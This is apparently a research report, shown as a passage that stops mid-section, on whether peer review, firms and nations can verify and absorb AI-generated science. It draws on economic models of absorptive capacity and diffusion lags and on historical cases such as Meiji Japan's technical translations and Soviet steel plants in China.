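# Whether human institutions can absorb and verify AI-generated science

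## The question and the ideas it rests on

A scientific result does little good until people other than its maker have checked it, learned it and found a use for it. Journals, universities, testing laboratories and regulators do most of this work. Economists who study how firms and countries take in outside knowledge call this absorption. AI systems now produce results far faster than they did a year ago. It is not yet clear whether the institutions that check and absorb them can keep up, and the answer may well differ between a theorem, which a computer can sometimes check, and a medicine, which has to go through years of trials.

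The difference in speed was plain by late 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days of that November, AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers), proofs in algebraic complexity theory, and a series of solutions to problems in combinatorics, some of them from a 16-year-old with a laptop. AI systems also write papers and search chemical compounds for drugs. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025) mentions a candidate antibiotic found in one such search.

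Checking has not sped up to match. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites figures showing that the publisher Elsevier received more than 4.2 million article submissions in 2025, about 20% more than the year before. In one major submission system, editors more than doubled the number of review invitations they sent over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. If both figures cover the same period, the number of reviews people agreed to write stayed roughly the same. *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* (Cory-Wright) makes a similar point about laboratory experiments and clinical trials, which are hard to scale up as fast as AI systems generate ideas. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, limited every submitter to two new papers a month, which it called a stopgap while its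 moderation adapts (Hahnel, 2026, *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*).

### Producing, verifying, understanding and using

Suppose an AI system, given thousands of records of steel joints under load, returns a formula for the weight at which a new type of bridge joint will break. At that point the formula is only a result, and it may be nonsense. An independent testing laboratory then builds two hundred joints, loads them until they fail, and finds that the formula predicts each breaking weight to within three per cent. This verifies the formula, at least for the sizes and temperatures the laboratory tried. But no engineer can say why the plate's thickness is raised to the power 1.7, or whether the formula would hold at forty below zero. Some years later a researcher derives the exponent from the way cracks spread through the weld, and engineers now understand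 the formula well enough to predict where it will go wrong. Bridge builders may still not use it, because the building code leaves it out and the steelworks lack the tools to make the joint.

These steps don't have to happen in that order. A contractor in a hurry could build with the formula on the day it appeared, and a code committee could reasonably adopt it after the laboratory tests but before anyone had explained the exponent. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) gives similar examples from medicine. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still use lithium that way.

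Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verifying a finding from understanding it. A finding is verified when someone has checked its correctness by methods the community accepts. It is understood when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. Digestion is the work of turning a verified finding into an understood one by explaining it, connecting it to what people already know and making it teachable. Their definition of verification counts researchers' checks of their own results. A stricter definition that requires an independent check suits this report's question better, because the worry is that whoever produces a result will vouch for it themselves.

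A formal proof is written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step. A successful check shows that the formal statement follows from its premises, but that statement may not capture what the mathematician had in mind.

Referees do more than verify papers. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) divides their work into judging novelty, significance and validity, and argues that validity often takes the most labour because the reader has to follow a long chain of reasoning through evidence, methods and assumptions. An expert can often form a first view of novelty and significance from an abstract and a figure. A machine that checked validity perfectly would therefore save referees a great deal of time, but they would still have to decide whether a correct paper matters.

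### Absorptive capacity

Absorptive capacity is the ability of a firm, field or country to recognise, understand and use knowledge produced elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) set out the concept for firms in *Absorptive Capacity*. It depends first on prior related expertise, which is what people must already know in a field before they can use a new result in it. For example, a structural engineer who sees the bridge formula can guess what it is for and where it might be wrong, but a city treasurer can't, however clearly it is printed.

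Expertise alone would not get the joint into a bridge. Somebody has to pay for new tools at the steelworks, retrain the welders and revise the code. Economists call such spending complementary investment: the training, equipment, reorganisation and rules that must come before new knowledge yields a benefit. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI in science to need a good deal of it, including a reorganisation of how laboratories work. They write the productivity of science, ω, as a product of four terms,

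ω = α × β × γ × δ,

where α stands for productivity in generating questions, β in generating ideas, γ in designing experiments and δ in testing. If AI multiplies β by ten and the flood of ideas cuts δ to a tenth, science gains nothing. But if δ merely stays where it was, the formula, taken literally, still gives the whole tenfold gain. It describes a drag on progress. A hard ceiling, where extra ideas add nothing because testing is full, would need a different formula, for example one in which the smallest term sets the total.

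The third idea, the diffusion lag, is the time between when a discovery or technology first appears and when a given place starts using it. The lag depends on the other two ideas, since a place that lacks the expertise or has not made the investment will wait longer. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies across 166 countries, with shorter lags for newer technologies.

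*Who Can Change Course?*, a 2026 review, cautions against treating every year of lag as waste when a theory about firms is applied to countries. It notes that countries have contested purposes and porous boundaries, and that some institutional delays protect legitimate interests. A drug trial, for example, delays a drug's release so that people can find out whether it works.

*AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* (Lovén, 2026) adds another kind of limit, "integration capacity", which is the amount of AI-delegated judgment a scientific community will accept before it stops trusting the journals and panels that allow it. A firm can build absorptive capacity by investing in it, but integration capacity is a property of the audience. Lovén thinks better tools cannot increase it, though checking the AI's judgments can. The idea is plausible, but as far as Lovén knows, nobody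 yet collects the data needed to measure it.

### Three feared outcomes

A verification bottleneck occurs when checking results, rather than producing them, limits the growth of reliable knowledge. Achim defines the term more precisely for peer review: as research becomes easier to produce, both the amount of verified knowledge and the time reviewers volunteer stop rising, and may fall, even if editors assign reviews as well as possible. One way to test for a bottleneck is to measure how much knowledge passes an independent check each year. If that amount stays flat or falls while output rises, this is evidence of a bottleneck, whereas growth in both would be evidence against one, even if many papers are still waiting for review. Another sign of a bottleneck is that adding referees or laboratories increases reliable knowledge while adding AI systems that write papers does not.

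A growing number of unchecked papers would not be enough to show this. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) defines a "verification gap" between scientific output and the ability to verify it, and extrapolates that the gap could grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 within five years. The calculation assumes that the length of task AI agents can complete will keep doubling every four to seven months, and that human checking will stay constant. The figure deserves little weight, because longer tasks do not necessarily mean more papers and human checking may not stay constant. Even with a gap that large, verified knowledge could grow steadily if nobody needed most of the unchecked work.

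The same paper is more useful on how reliable science was before AI. In 2015, researchers could replicate only 36% of psychology studies with statistically significant results. Journals were already publishing many findings that could not be replicated, so a fair test of any of these fears compares science now with science in that period.

Unexamined uptake means acting on a result before anyone independent has checked it, and it can build up unnoticed. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes how researchers carry AI contributions into later claims or decisions without adequate examination, creating a debt of validation work that someone must finish before the later claims are safe to rely on. One could test for unexamined uptake by taking results that people have acted on, whether in a product, a prescription or the premises of another paper, and counting how many had passed an independent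 check beforehand. A rising share without one would support the fear. Evidence that users wait or run their own tests first would count against it. Evidence that people act before a check only where a mistake is easy to reverse would also count against it, to a degree. A drug that has passed its trials but lacks an explanation is not a case of unexamined uptake.

That drug is relevant to the fear of losing human understanding, which is the hardest of the fears to define. Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into comprehension (people can explain a claim, along with its methods and limits), critical assessment (they can challenge the claim and reject it if necessary) and capability retention (they can keep doing the work without depending wholly on one AI system). They suggest using the gap between verified and understood findings as one indicator of how much a field depends on AI.

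The share of verified results that people understand can fall without anyone losing understanding they had. If people understand 1,000 of 2,000 verified results this year and 1,100 of 10,000 next year, the share falls from 50% to 11%. Loss in the strict sense means that, without the machine, people explain, criticise or carry out the work worse than their predecessors did. If they do it as well as before, a wide gap between verified and understood results is a backlog of things to learn.

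One objection is that science loses understanding all the time, since few researchers could compute by hand what their statistical software computes. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in such cases the understanding usually moved to other people, such as specialists and toolmakers, whom one could still question, whereas AI can take over a task and leave no human who understands it. That seems right, and it means that the test applies to whole communities, so a physicist's inability to derive a formula is not evidence of loss unless nobody else in the field can derive it either.

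Easing one of these problems can create another. When a computer checks a formal proof, no one has to wait for a referee, but there is also no referee who might learn the argument by checking it. Dropping checks altogether would clear the queue immediately, but people would then be using unexamined results.

### When machines also learn

Nearly all the evidence on absorption concerns knowledge that some people produced and others had to learn. Pedota argues in *Minds and machines*, a 2026 article in *Research Policy*, that the theory of absorption has also assumed for three decades that only humans learn. People learn by association, connecting new ideas to ones they already have, so a firm full of chemists keeps getting better at chemistry but struggles with other subjects. A machine-learning system picks out statistical patterns. On Pedota's account, what it can learn depends on the quality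 of its algorithms and on the amount, variety and quality of its data, not on what the firm already knows about the field. If that is correct, a firm needs less prior expertise in a field to absorb new knowledge from it.

Drawing on a literature survey and 40 interviews at eight small or medium-sized Italian firms that treat AI as a core asset, Pedota proposes four additions to the theory. First, a firm's accumulated data, from any field, becomes part of its stock of knowledge. Second, gathering and managing data becomes a separate effort that competes with ordinary research for resources. Third, a trained model can store tacit knowledge, the know-how that experienced people struggle to put into words, so that colleagues elsewhere in the firm can use it. Fourth, firms need "cognitive duality", the capability to combine knowledge of a domain with knowledge of AI, usually by having the two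 kinds of expert work closely together.

Pedota grants that employees who draw on stored know-how are mainly using it and only partly learning. They may learn something from following a model's recommendations, especially if the model comes with an explanation of them. As with the bridge formula, people can use the recommendations without understanding them. Cognitive duality still requires a human expert, because it takes someone who knows the field to notice that conditions have changed and the model no longer fits them. One head of innovation told Pedota that in ten years they had never seen a deep-learning specialist with enough insight into a specific business problem to produce a disruptive innovation.

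The evidence is thin for such a large revision. All eight firms sell AI as well as use it, the study has no ordinary firms for comparison, and Pedota leaves measuring whether any of the four additions improves innovation to later work. Several of the firms work in areas like credit scoring and medical diagnostics, where the material to absorb is data, which is different from a surprising theorem. The interviews are fair evidence that machines change which expertise a firm needs, but they don't show how much of the old expertise it could do without.

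AI could also make absorption easier in simpler ways. Agrawal and colleagues point to tools that turn papers into podcasts or compile reviews of research, which help scientists keep up with a literature too large to read. Firms have long had people who translate outside knowledge for their colleagues, though Cohen and Levinthal observed that the colleagues still needed some background of their own. They may need less of it when the translator is an AI that can answer as many basic questions as they have. Or they may only feel that they need less. *Managing Verification Debt* warns that fluent AI output can leave researchers with an illusion of understanding. When OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results in October 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he expected new uses to follow if and when mathematicians understood the ideas,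 unless people are happy to leave the understanding and applying to AI as well. In that case, a theory about how people learn would not be a good guide to what happens next.

Machines can also check scientific work, which could in principle remove the bottleneck. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that finding an error is harder than confirming one that somebody has pointed out, because finding it requires searching the whole argument rather than examining one place closely. AI systems could then do the searching and leave experts the shorter job of ruling on each suspected error. However, a paper may still be wrong even if the AI systems find no errors in it.

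Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem by itself, for two reasons. First, paper mills and careless authors can keep using cheap, unreliable systems as long as journals reward papers that look plausible. Second, a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, but someone must apply a better checker to each one. The first reason is hard to dispute for journals that accept submissions from anyone, but it has less force inside a company that checks its own results before spending money on them. The second looks weaker, because a checker is also software, and a journal can run it on ten thousand papers if it is good enough and cheap enough. Ma cites benchmarks on which automated checkers missed too many serious errors to serve as a filter, but such scores go out of date quickly. Running more copies of the software helps much less when the check is a clinical trial or a week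 at the furnace.

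## How firms absorb outside knowledge

In their 1989 article *Innovation and Learning*, Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm's research produces new information and also makes the firm better at using information that other people produced. Economists had long treated published research as almost free. Because a firm that paid for a discovery could not stop its rivals from learning about it, each firm had a reason to spend too little on research and wait for the others. Cohen and Levinthal agreed that knowledge leaks out, but denied that absorbing it is free. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, point out that leaks can increase an industry's research spending, because a firm needs research of its own to use what leaks from its competitors.

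Cohen and Levinthal's 1990 article bases its account of how firms absorb outside knowledge on the psychology of memory. In one experiment it cites, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, because they already understood what many of the concepts were for.

### The model

The 1989 article puts the argument into one equation:

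z = M + γ(θ·ΣM_others + T)

Dreyfus defines the terms in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*. The firm adds z to its stock of knowledge in a given period and invests M in its own research. ΣM_others is the combined research of all its rivals, and θ is the fraction of it that leaks out, from 0 (perfect secrecy) to 1. T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as the output of university and government laboratories. The bracket therefore contains all the outside knowledge within the firm's reach. The firm's absorptive capacity, γ, is the fraction of that knowledge it can take in and use, also from 0 to 1.

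The important assumption is that γ, the share of outside knowledge a firm can use, rises with M, the firm's own research, though each further unit of research raises it by less. It rises because people who work on a problem themselves can follow what others write about it and judge which parts matter. A firm with a γ of zero gains nothing from outside knowledge. Suppose a firm does 10 units of research, 100 units of outside knowledge are within reach, and γ is 0.10. It gains 10 + 10 = 20 units. If it doubles its research and γ rises to 0.18, it gains 20 + 18 = 38, an increase of 18. With 200 units within reach, the same doubling would raise the gain from 30 to 56, an increase of 26. The firm's own research is therefore more valuable when more outside knowledge is available.

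Cohen and Levinthal expect firms to absorb a smaller share of outside knowledge, and to depend more on their own research to absorb it, when that knowledge is complex, poorly written down or remote from their needs. They add that firms in a fast-moving field need a larger staff to keep up.

The equation itself leaves that last point out. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, object that the fraction a firm absorbs does not depend on how much outside research there is. If AI systems multiplied the outside knowledge by ten, a firm with the same staff would absorb ten times as much, which is hard to believe if people have to read it. Leahy and Neary also discuss a formula from Kamien and Zang in which

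usable outside research = (1 − δ) · x^δ · X^(1−δ),

where x is the firm's own research, X is its rivals' research and δ, between 0 and 1, is the difficulty of absorbing it. At δ = 0.5, ten times as much outside research gives the firm about 3.2 times as much it can use. At δ = 0.9 it gives only about 1.26 times as much. To use ten times as much, the firm would have to do ten times as much research of its own. This seems the better guide to a flood of AI-generated results, at least while people do the absorbing, though Kamien and Zang designed it for research by rival firms.

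Leahy and Neary also object to Cohen and Levinthal's assumption that the harder outside knowledge is to learn, the more a firm's own research helps. If the knowledge is impossible to absorb, no amount of in-house research will help. A firm's own research adds most to absorption when outside knowledge is moderately hard to learn.

Cohen and Levinthal describe "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. Without people in the field, the firm misses signs that the field has become valuable. By the time it notices, catching up costs more because it has less knowledge to build on. They mention the calculator industry, where the change from electromechanical to electronic machines drove out a number of firms. Lockout can happen even when each of the firm's decisions is rational.

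### The survey evidence

Cohen and Levinthal could not observe γ directly. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn, they should spend more on it where there is more to learn and learning is harder. To test this, they combined a survey of managers of American industrial laboratories with government data for 1975 to 1977 on 1,719 business units in 318 firms. The managers rated, on a seven-point scale, the relevance of eleven fields of science to progress in their line of business and the importance of outside sources such as universities and suppliers.

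The test assumed that firms find it harder to learn from basic sciences like physics than from applied ones like metallurgy, because basic researchers rarely have a particular firm's problems in mind. The prediction held. In one of the main estimates, a one-point higher rating for a basic science went with research spending that was higher by about 0.19% of sales, while the same increase for an applied science went with spending that was lower by 0.08% of sales. Computer science was an exception, because it was classed as applied but its results looked more like those of a basic science. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that its rapid pace made it harder to keep up with, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

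The outside sources also ranked in the predicted order, with university knowledge most strongly associated with a firm's own research, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers. Not every difference between adjacent sources was statistically significant. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where more knowledge leaked out, though this result fell just short of significance in one of the estimation methods.

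All of this is evidence about what firms spent. It fits the idea that they were paying to learn, but it doesn't show how much they learned.

### Papers, people and patents

More recently, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) separated the kinds of outside knowledge in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, asking how established American firms respond to universities' published papers, PhD graduates and patented inventions. Their sample included 3,372 publicly traded firms between 1980 and 2015, all with some research spending and at least one patent.

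They first worked out which science was relevant to each firm. For papers, they used the fields in which the firm's own scientists had recently published. For graduates, they used a language model to compare the abstracts of 771,023 American dissertations with the abstracts of the firm's patents. For inventions, they counted university patents in the technical classes where the firm already held patents.

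A simple correlation between university and corporate research would mislead, because a breakthrough in batteries, for example, would prompt both universities and firms to do more research. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for changes in university science that had nothing to do with technology. They used the part of each federal agency's research budget that they could predict from the party make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set it. If a change of politicians brings an agency more money, the firms closest to the science it funds have more relevant university papers, graduates and patents to draw on, for reasons unrelated to their own prospects.

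The table gives the effects of an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity typically varies.

| More of this relevant to a firm | The firm's patents | Its scientific papers | Its employment of prominent scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD graduates | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| University patents | −51% | −33% | −8% |
| University papers | little effect | little effect | little effect |

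More graduates also raised profits, while more university patents lowered them. Arora and colleagues take the fall as a sign that university inventions mostly reach the market through start-ups that compete with the established firm. The later journal version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, softens the finding on papers. It reports that firms on average showed little direct response to them at the time, but that the response was stronger in the life sciences and among firms near the technological frontier. The life sciences result is relevant here because drug discovery is one of the fields where people have the highest hopes for AI.

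Papers may still be useful to firms despite these results. The graduates and university inventors both learned from papers, and a paper's effect may take longer to appear than the study could detect. The study also measured how much research and invention firms did, not how much outside knowledge they used. In its model, free knowledge can replace some of a firm's research, but it also makes inventing cheaper, and a firm that invents more has more reason to do research. These effects could cancel out, so a firm might use a great deal of published science without visibly changing how much research it does.

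A university paper is often a by-product of training a student, who spends years on the work and then takes a job in industry, bringing knowledge of failed attempts and half-formed ideas that were never published. An AI system can write a thousand papers without training any student. If firms benefited mainly from the graduates, ten times as many papers would do little for the average established firm, at least until somebody turned them into products or taught people what was in them. The effect might be larger in the life sciences.

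AI systems can supply more than papers. If they deliver finished designs, the better comparison is with university patents, which firms responded to by cutting their own research. On Cohen and Levinthal's account, such cuts would save money but lower γ in later years. The comparison is loose because, unlike a university patent, a design ordered from an AI system need not come with a start-up that competes with the firm. An AI agent that can do a chemist's job is in some ways closer to a graduate than to a paper, but a graduate works for one employer at a time, while every rival can rent the same agent.

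When every firm can get the same knowledge, using it first may matter more. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi (2023) found in *First-mover Advantage and the Private Value of Public Science* that firms gained little on average from using public science, especially in crowded technical fields. The first firm to use a piece of science gained more, partly because it could secure broader patents. Firms that took part in scientific research themselves were more likely to be first. Firms could therefore have good reason to keep their own scientists even if AI produced a large volume of public results that were free and easy to read.

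### Paying first

Even with the right people, a firm can't use a result until it has invested in changes like new procedures, retrained staff and reorganised data. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain that this investment can make a useful technology look like a failure at first, because accountants don't record much of the spending as assets.

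A hypothetical company has 100 employees who make 100 instruments a year. It buys an AI system for designing them, and ten employees spend a year rewriting procedures and retraining their colleagues instead of making instruments. The company makes 90 instruments with the same 100 people, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But those ten employees taught the company how to use the system, and if the accounts valued their work at ten instruments, productivity would not have changed. The following year, all 100 employees return to production and make 120 instruments. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 90 to 120. This overstates the improvement, because output is only 20% above the original 100, and part of that gain is a return on the previous year's unrecorded investment. A plot of measured productivity over time dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

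Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the idea to the American economy. After counting the hidden investments that went with computer hardware and software, they estimated that the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% above the official figure.

Data on individual firms suggest that the dip can also involve real losses. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues used Census Bureau surveys of American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI for industrial uses became less productive and less profitable in the short run, and the losses were concentrated in older businesses. About a third of the loss at older plants came from dropping structured management practices that had worked before. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived grew faster later on, but the average early adopter, including those that failed,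 may have done worse. The surveys cover technology from 2021 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how long the dip lasts with current systems.

A manager whose expensive AI project has produced nothing can always use the J-curve as an excuse and say that the company is still at the bottom of it. To make that claim testable, the firm would have to say in advance what it is building, when the benefits should appear and what would count as failure. For AI-generated research, the hidden investment might include a laboratory that can test more candidates or a production line that can switch materials. Until those exist, extra results may add to the firm's costs and bring little benefit.

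### Is research spending a good measure?

Many studies measure a firm's absorptive capacity by its research spending, usually divided by its sales. Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003) review several of these studies in *Absorptive Capacity: Antecedents, Models and Outcomes*. In one, on makers of computer modems, product development improved as research spending rose relative to sales, up to a point, and then got worse.

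That result is hard to interpret with this measure. Too much absorptive capacity may really do harm, for example because specialists become so used to their own way of working that they ignore outsiders, a danger Cohen and Levinthal warned about. Or the firms that spent most may have been in trouble or working on harder problems. Research spending is also correlated with having rich customers, good managers and a promising technology. The causation may even run backwards, since a firm that gets more out of each dollar of research has good reason to spend more. And a firm at the frontier may do a lot of research but have few outsiders left to learn from.

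*The Effects of Absorptive Capacity on Innovation Performance*, by Harris, Krenz and Moffat, treats absorptive capacity as something that can't be observed directly and infers it from several answers that firms gave to European innovation surveys. Leahy and Neary find a study of exporters by Wakelin especially persuasive. It used one set of data to sort firms into innovators and non-innovators and another to measure the research spilling over from others, and found that the innovators' exports responded more to that research. This avoids using one number to measure both, but innovators may differ from other firms in many ways besides what they know. The evidence that prior expertise helps firms absorb knowledge is still good, because such different methods support the same conclusion. The size of the effect is much less certain, and we would need to know it to predict what happens when outside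 research multiplies.

### Can AI replace the in-house expert?

Cohen and Levinthal allowed for an extreme case in which a firm needs no specialised expertise to absorb outside knowledge, so doing its own research would not help it absorb more. A sufficiently good AI assistant might create this situation by explaining any paper to anyone and showing how it applies to the firm's product.

AI's effect on the value of in-house research depends on whether it helps firms find outside knowledge or understand it. Dreyfus extended the 1989 model by making firms pay to search for outside knowledge, and found that search and in-house research complement each other. If AI makes search cheaper, firms can reach more outside knowledge, and the people who can understand it become more valuable. If AI does the understanding, those people become less valuable. In the earlier example, doubling in-house research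 from 10 to 20 units brought the firm 18 more units of knowledge. If an assistant raises γ to 0.50 for the smaller research department and 0.52 for the larger one, the firm is far better off at either size, but doubling its research brings only 12 more units, 10 of them its own discoveries.

Cohen and Levinthal doubted that firms could buy absorptive capacity by hiring people, paying consultants or taking over other companies. Newcomers do not know the firm's routines, its unusual requirements or whom to ask, and much of this is never written down. A new AI assistant has the same problem, even though it can read every document the firm owns, which no consultant would do. Any expertise the firm saves by using AI is also partly offset by the knowledge of AI that Pedota thinks firms need.

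Few direct tests exist, and they study people more than whole firms. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble work on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups produced more balanced proposals. This is evidence that an assistant can substitute for a colleague from another department. But everyone in the experiment already knew the business, and the judges scored proposals rather than working products.

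An earlier experiment with small-business owners in Kenya, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2023), suggests the opposite. Access to an AI adviser made no difference on average. It improved results for owners whose businesses had been doing well and worsened them for those who had been struggling. This looks like an effect of absorptive capacity, since the advice was available to everyone but useful mainly to those who could already run a business. Both experiments used models far weaker than today's, and a better adviser might also help struggling owners. A proper test of substitution would give the assistant to some firms at random and measure whether those without researchers caught up with those that had them in using outside discoveries.

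Such a test should also count mistakes. In Cohen and Levinthal's equation, all outside knowledge is useful, so absorbing it can only add to what a firm knows. But some unchecked AI results are false. An assistant that makes them easy to understand and apply raises γ, the share of outside knowledge a firm can absorb, for errors as well. A firm that has let its experts go may not discover those errors until its product fails.

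## How nations absorb outside knowledge, and how long it takes

Economists linked a country's skills to how fast it learns well before they did the same for firms. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) begins with American farmers. Better-educated farmers adopted profitable new methods earlier because they could read the farm journals and tell promising ideas from bad ones. Less-educated farmers waited until a method had worked for their educated friends, which Nelson and Phelps considered prudent. Nelson and Phelps acknowledged that education might not explain the whole pattern, since educated farmers often came from prosperous families that were open to new methods anyway.

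### The catch-up equation

Nelson and Phelps turned this observation into a model of a whole economy:

dA/dt = Φ(h) · (T − A)

T is the level of technology a country would use if every useful technique spread instantly, and A is the level it actually uses. Each year the country closes a fraction Φ of the gap between them, such as 4%. Φ is called the absorption rate, and it rises with h, the education of the people who decide what to adopt. Meanwhile, the frontier T grows at rate g.

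In the long run these two movements balance and A grows as fast as T. Setting gA equal to Φ(T − A) gives the steady ratio of practice to frontier:

A/T = Φ/(Φ + g)

The table works this out for a slow and a fast frontier, with Φ at 4% in both.

| Frontier growth (g) | Practice as a share of the frontier | Age of the technology in use | Long-run growth of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 0.67 | 20 years | 2% a year |
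| 10% a year | 0.29 | 12.5 years | 10% a year |

Suppose AI raised frontier growth from 2% to 10% a year and people learned no faster than before. The country would fall from two-thirds of the frontier to less than a third, but the technology it uses would improve faster, with growth rising from 2% a year to about 4.4% after five years and 6.5% after ten, and eventually approaching 10%. Despite the wider gap, the technology in use would be fewer years old, because a fast-moving frontier takes less time to open a gap of a given size. A widening gap between what AI has discovered and what people use is therefore poor evidence that absorption has failed.

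Education also becomes more valuable when the frontier grows faster. If education raises the absorption rate, Φ, from 4% to 5%, the long-run level of practice rises by 7% when the frontier grows at 2%, and by 17% when it grows at 10%. The country would need an absorption rate of 20% to stay at two-thirds of the faster frontier.

The reassuring result depends on the equation's assumption that a country learns faster the further behind it is, without limit. Leahy and Neary's objection to the firm model applies here too, since people with ten times as much to learn may not learn ten times as much. One variant of the equation multiplies the right-hand side by A/T, so that a country far behind the frontier has trouble using what it finds there. The country's practice can then never improve faster than Φ. If Φ is 4% and the frontier grows at 10%, the country still improves by up to 4% a year, but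 it falls further behind forever. The two versions differ much less when the frontier grows at 2%, so experience with slow frontiers is not much help in choosing between them.

T also includes only techniques that work, so a million unchecked AI-generated results might raise it a great deal or hardly at all.

### Research and catch-up in rich countries

Nelson and Phelps's equation included education but not research. Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the two faces of R&D*, studied both, using productivity figures for industries in twelve OECD countries. They found that research produces inventions and also helps an industry that is behind to catch up with the leader, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory of firms implies. Both effects were statistically significant and economically important. Education also mattered a good deal, while trade had only a small effect. An earlier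 version of the paper, covering thirteen countries, found that productivity levels within industries had converged since 1970.

This is fairly weak evidence about causes. An industry that expects to grow has good reason to spend more on research, and a government that funds research well may also do other useful things. The result shows that the pattern Cohen and Levinthal described for American firms also holds across countries, but it doesn't show what would happen if a government doubled an industry's research budget. Cases where knowledge arrived suddenly, or reached some places and not others for reasons unrelated to their prospects, can help answer that question.

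### Dictionaries in Meiji Japan

In 1870, a person who could read only Arabic had access to 71 technical books. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) searched library catalogues in 33 languages for *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* and found that 84% of technical books were in English, French, German or Italian.

Japanese readers were not much better off. In the years before 1867, a lord interested in machine spinning had an English book on the cotton industry, but his technical adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, could not read it. The lord sent it to Nagasaki, where translating it into Dutch, which Ishikawa knew, took a year. Ishikawa had advised the lord for eleven years by the time he could establish Japan's first machine-spinning mill.

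Translating straight into Japanese was difficult because the language had no words for railways, steam engines or telegraphs. Translators also had to agree on the new words, or each book would use different ones. A government institute built the words from Chinese characters that literate Japanese already knew, so a telegraph became *denshin*, or "electric message". It published a small English-Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one with more technical terms came out in 1871. The number of new Japanese words rose from about 100 a year to more than 1,000.

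The government also paid for many of the translations. About three-quarters of the translators Juhász and colleagues could identify were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to do the work, because anybody could paraphrase a finished translation and sell it. Between 1880 and 1890, the number of technical books in the national library's catalogue rose from 706 to 2,823. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 and around 60% by the end of the century.

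To test whether the books contributed, Juhász and colleagues measured how much each industry could learn from them by comparing the wording of English technical manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals shared a lot of vocabulary with the patents, while charcoal manuals shared very little because the Industrial Revolution had hardly changed charcoal making. Across 71 Japanese industries, an overlap one standard deviation higher was associated with export growth 12 percentage points a year faster between 1880 and 1910, and productivity growth 1.2 points faster.

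The timing supports the view that technical books helped Japan's industries grow. Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and carried out many of its main reforms by 1875, yet from 1875 to 1880 the industries with the most to learn from British technology grew more slowly than others. They began to grow faster than others around 1890, when technical books had become plentiful. Regions where people spoke one of the four languages with many technical books showed a pattern similar to Japan's, while on average regions without such books did not.

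Schooling is harder to rule out. The share of girls in elementary school rose from 15% in 1874 to 72% in 1890, and the share of boys from 40% to 91%, almost exactly when the books appeared. An industry with a lot to learn from books would also gain a lot from workers who could read them. Japan also hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, though most came earlier. The study is therefore better evidence for books, schools and teachers together than for translation alone. Juhász and colleagues think translation was necessary but not sufficient. They point to China, which went from about 1,000 technical books in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but whose average income in 1961 was barely higher than in 1950, probably because of Mao's economic policies.

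### Soviet machines with and without engineers

*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) uses an accident of history to separate the effects of training and equipment. In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build industrial clusters that included 304 steel plants, designed as copies of Soviet ones. Each plant was supposed to receive modern machinery and then about three years of training from Soviet experts. Fires, floods and railway accidents delayed the deliveries, and in July 1960, after the two governments fell out, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped sending machines. By then 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither and kept using old Chinese equipment.

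Three Chinese steel plants meant to be copies of the same Soviet original show how arbitrary this was. Baotou received its blast furnace and its experts. Tangshan received the furnace, but the experts never arrived, partly because their translators had been slow to learn Chinese. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan. An American specialist who visited in the early 1960s found Baotou producing high-quality steel. At Tangshan, which had the same modern furnace, workers were copying Soviet designs without thinking, and the plant scrapped an enormous amount of its output.

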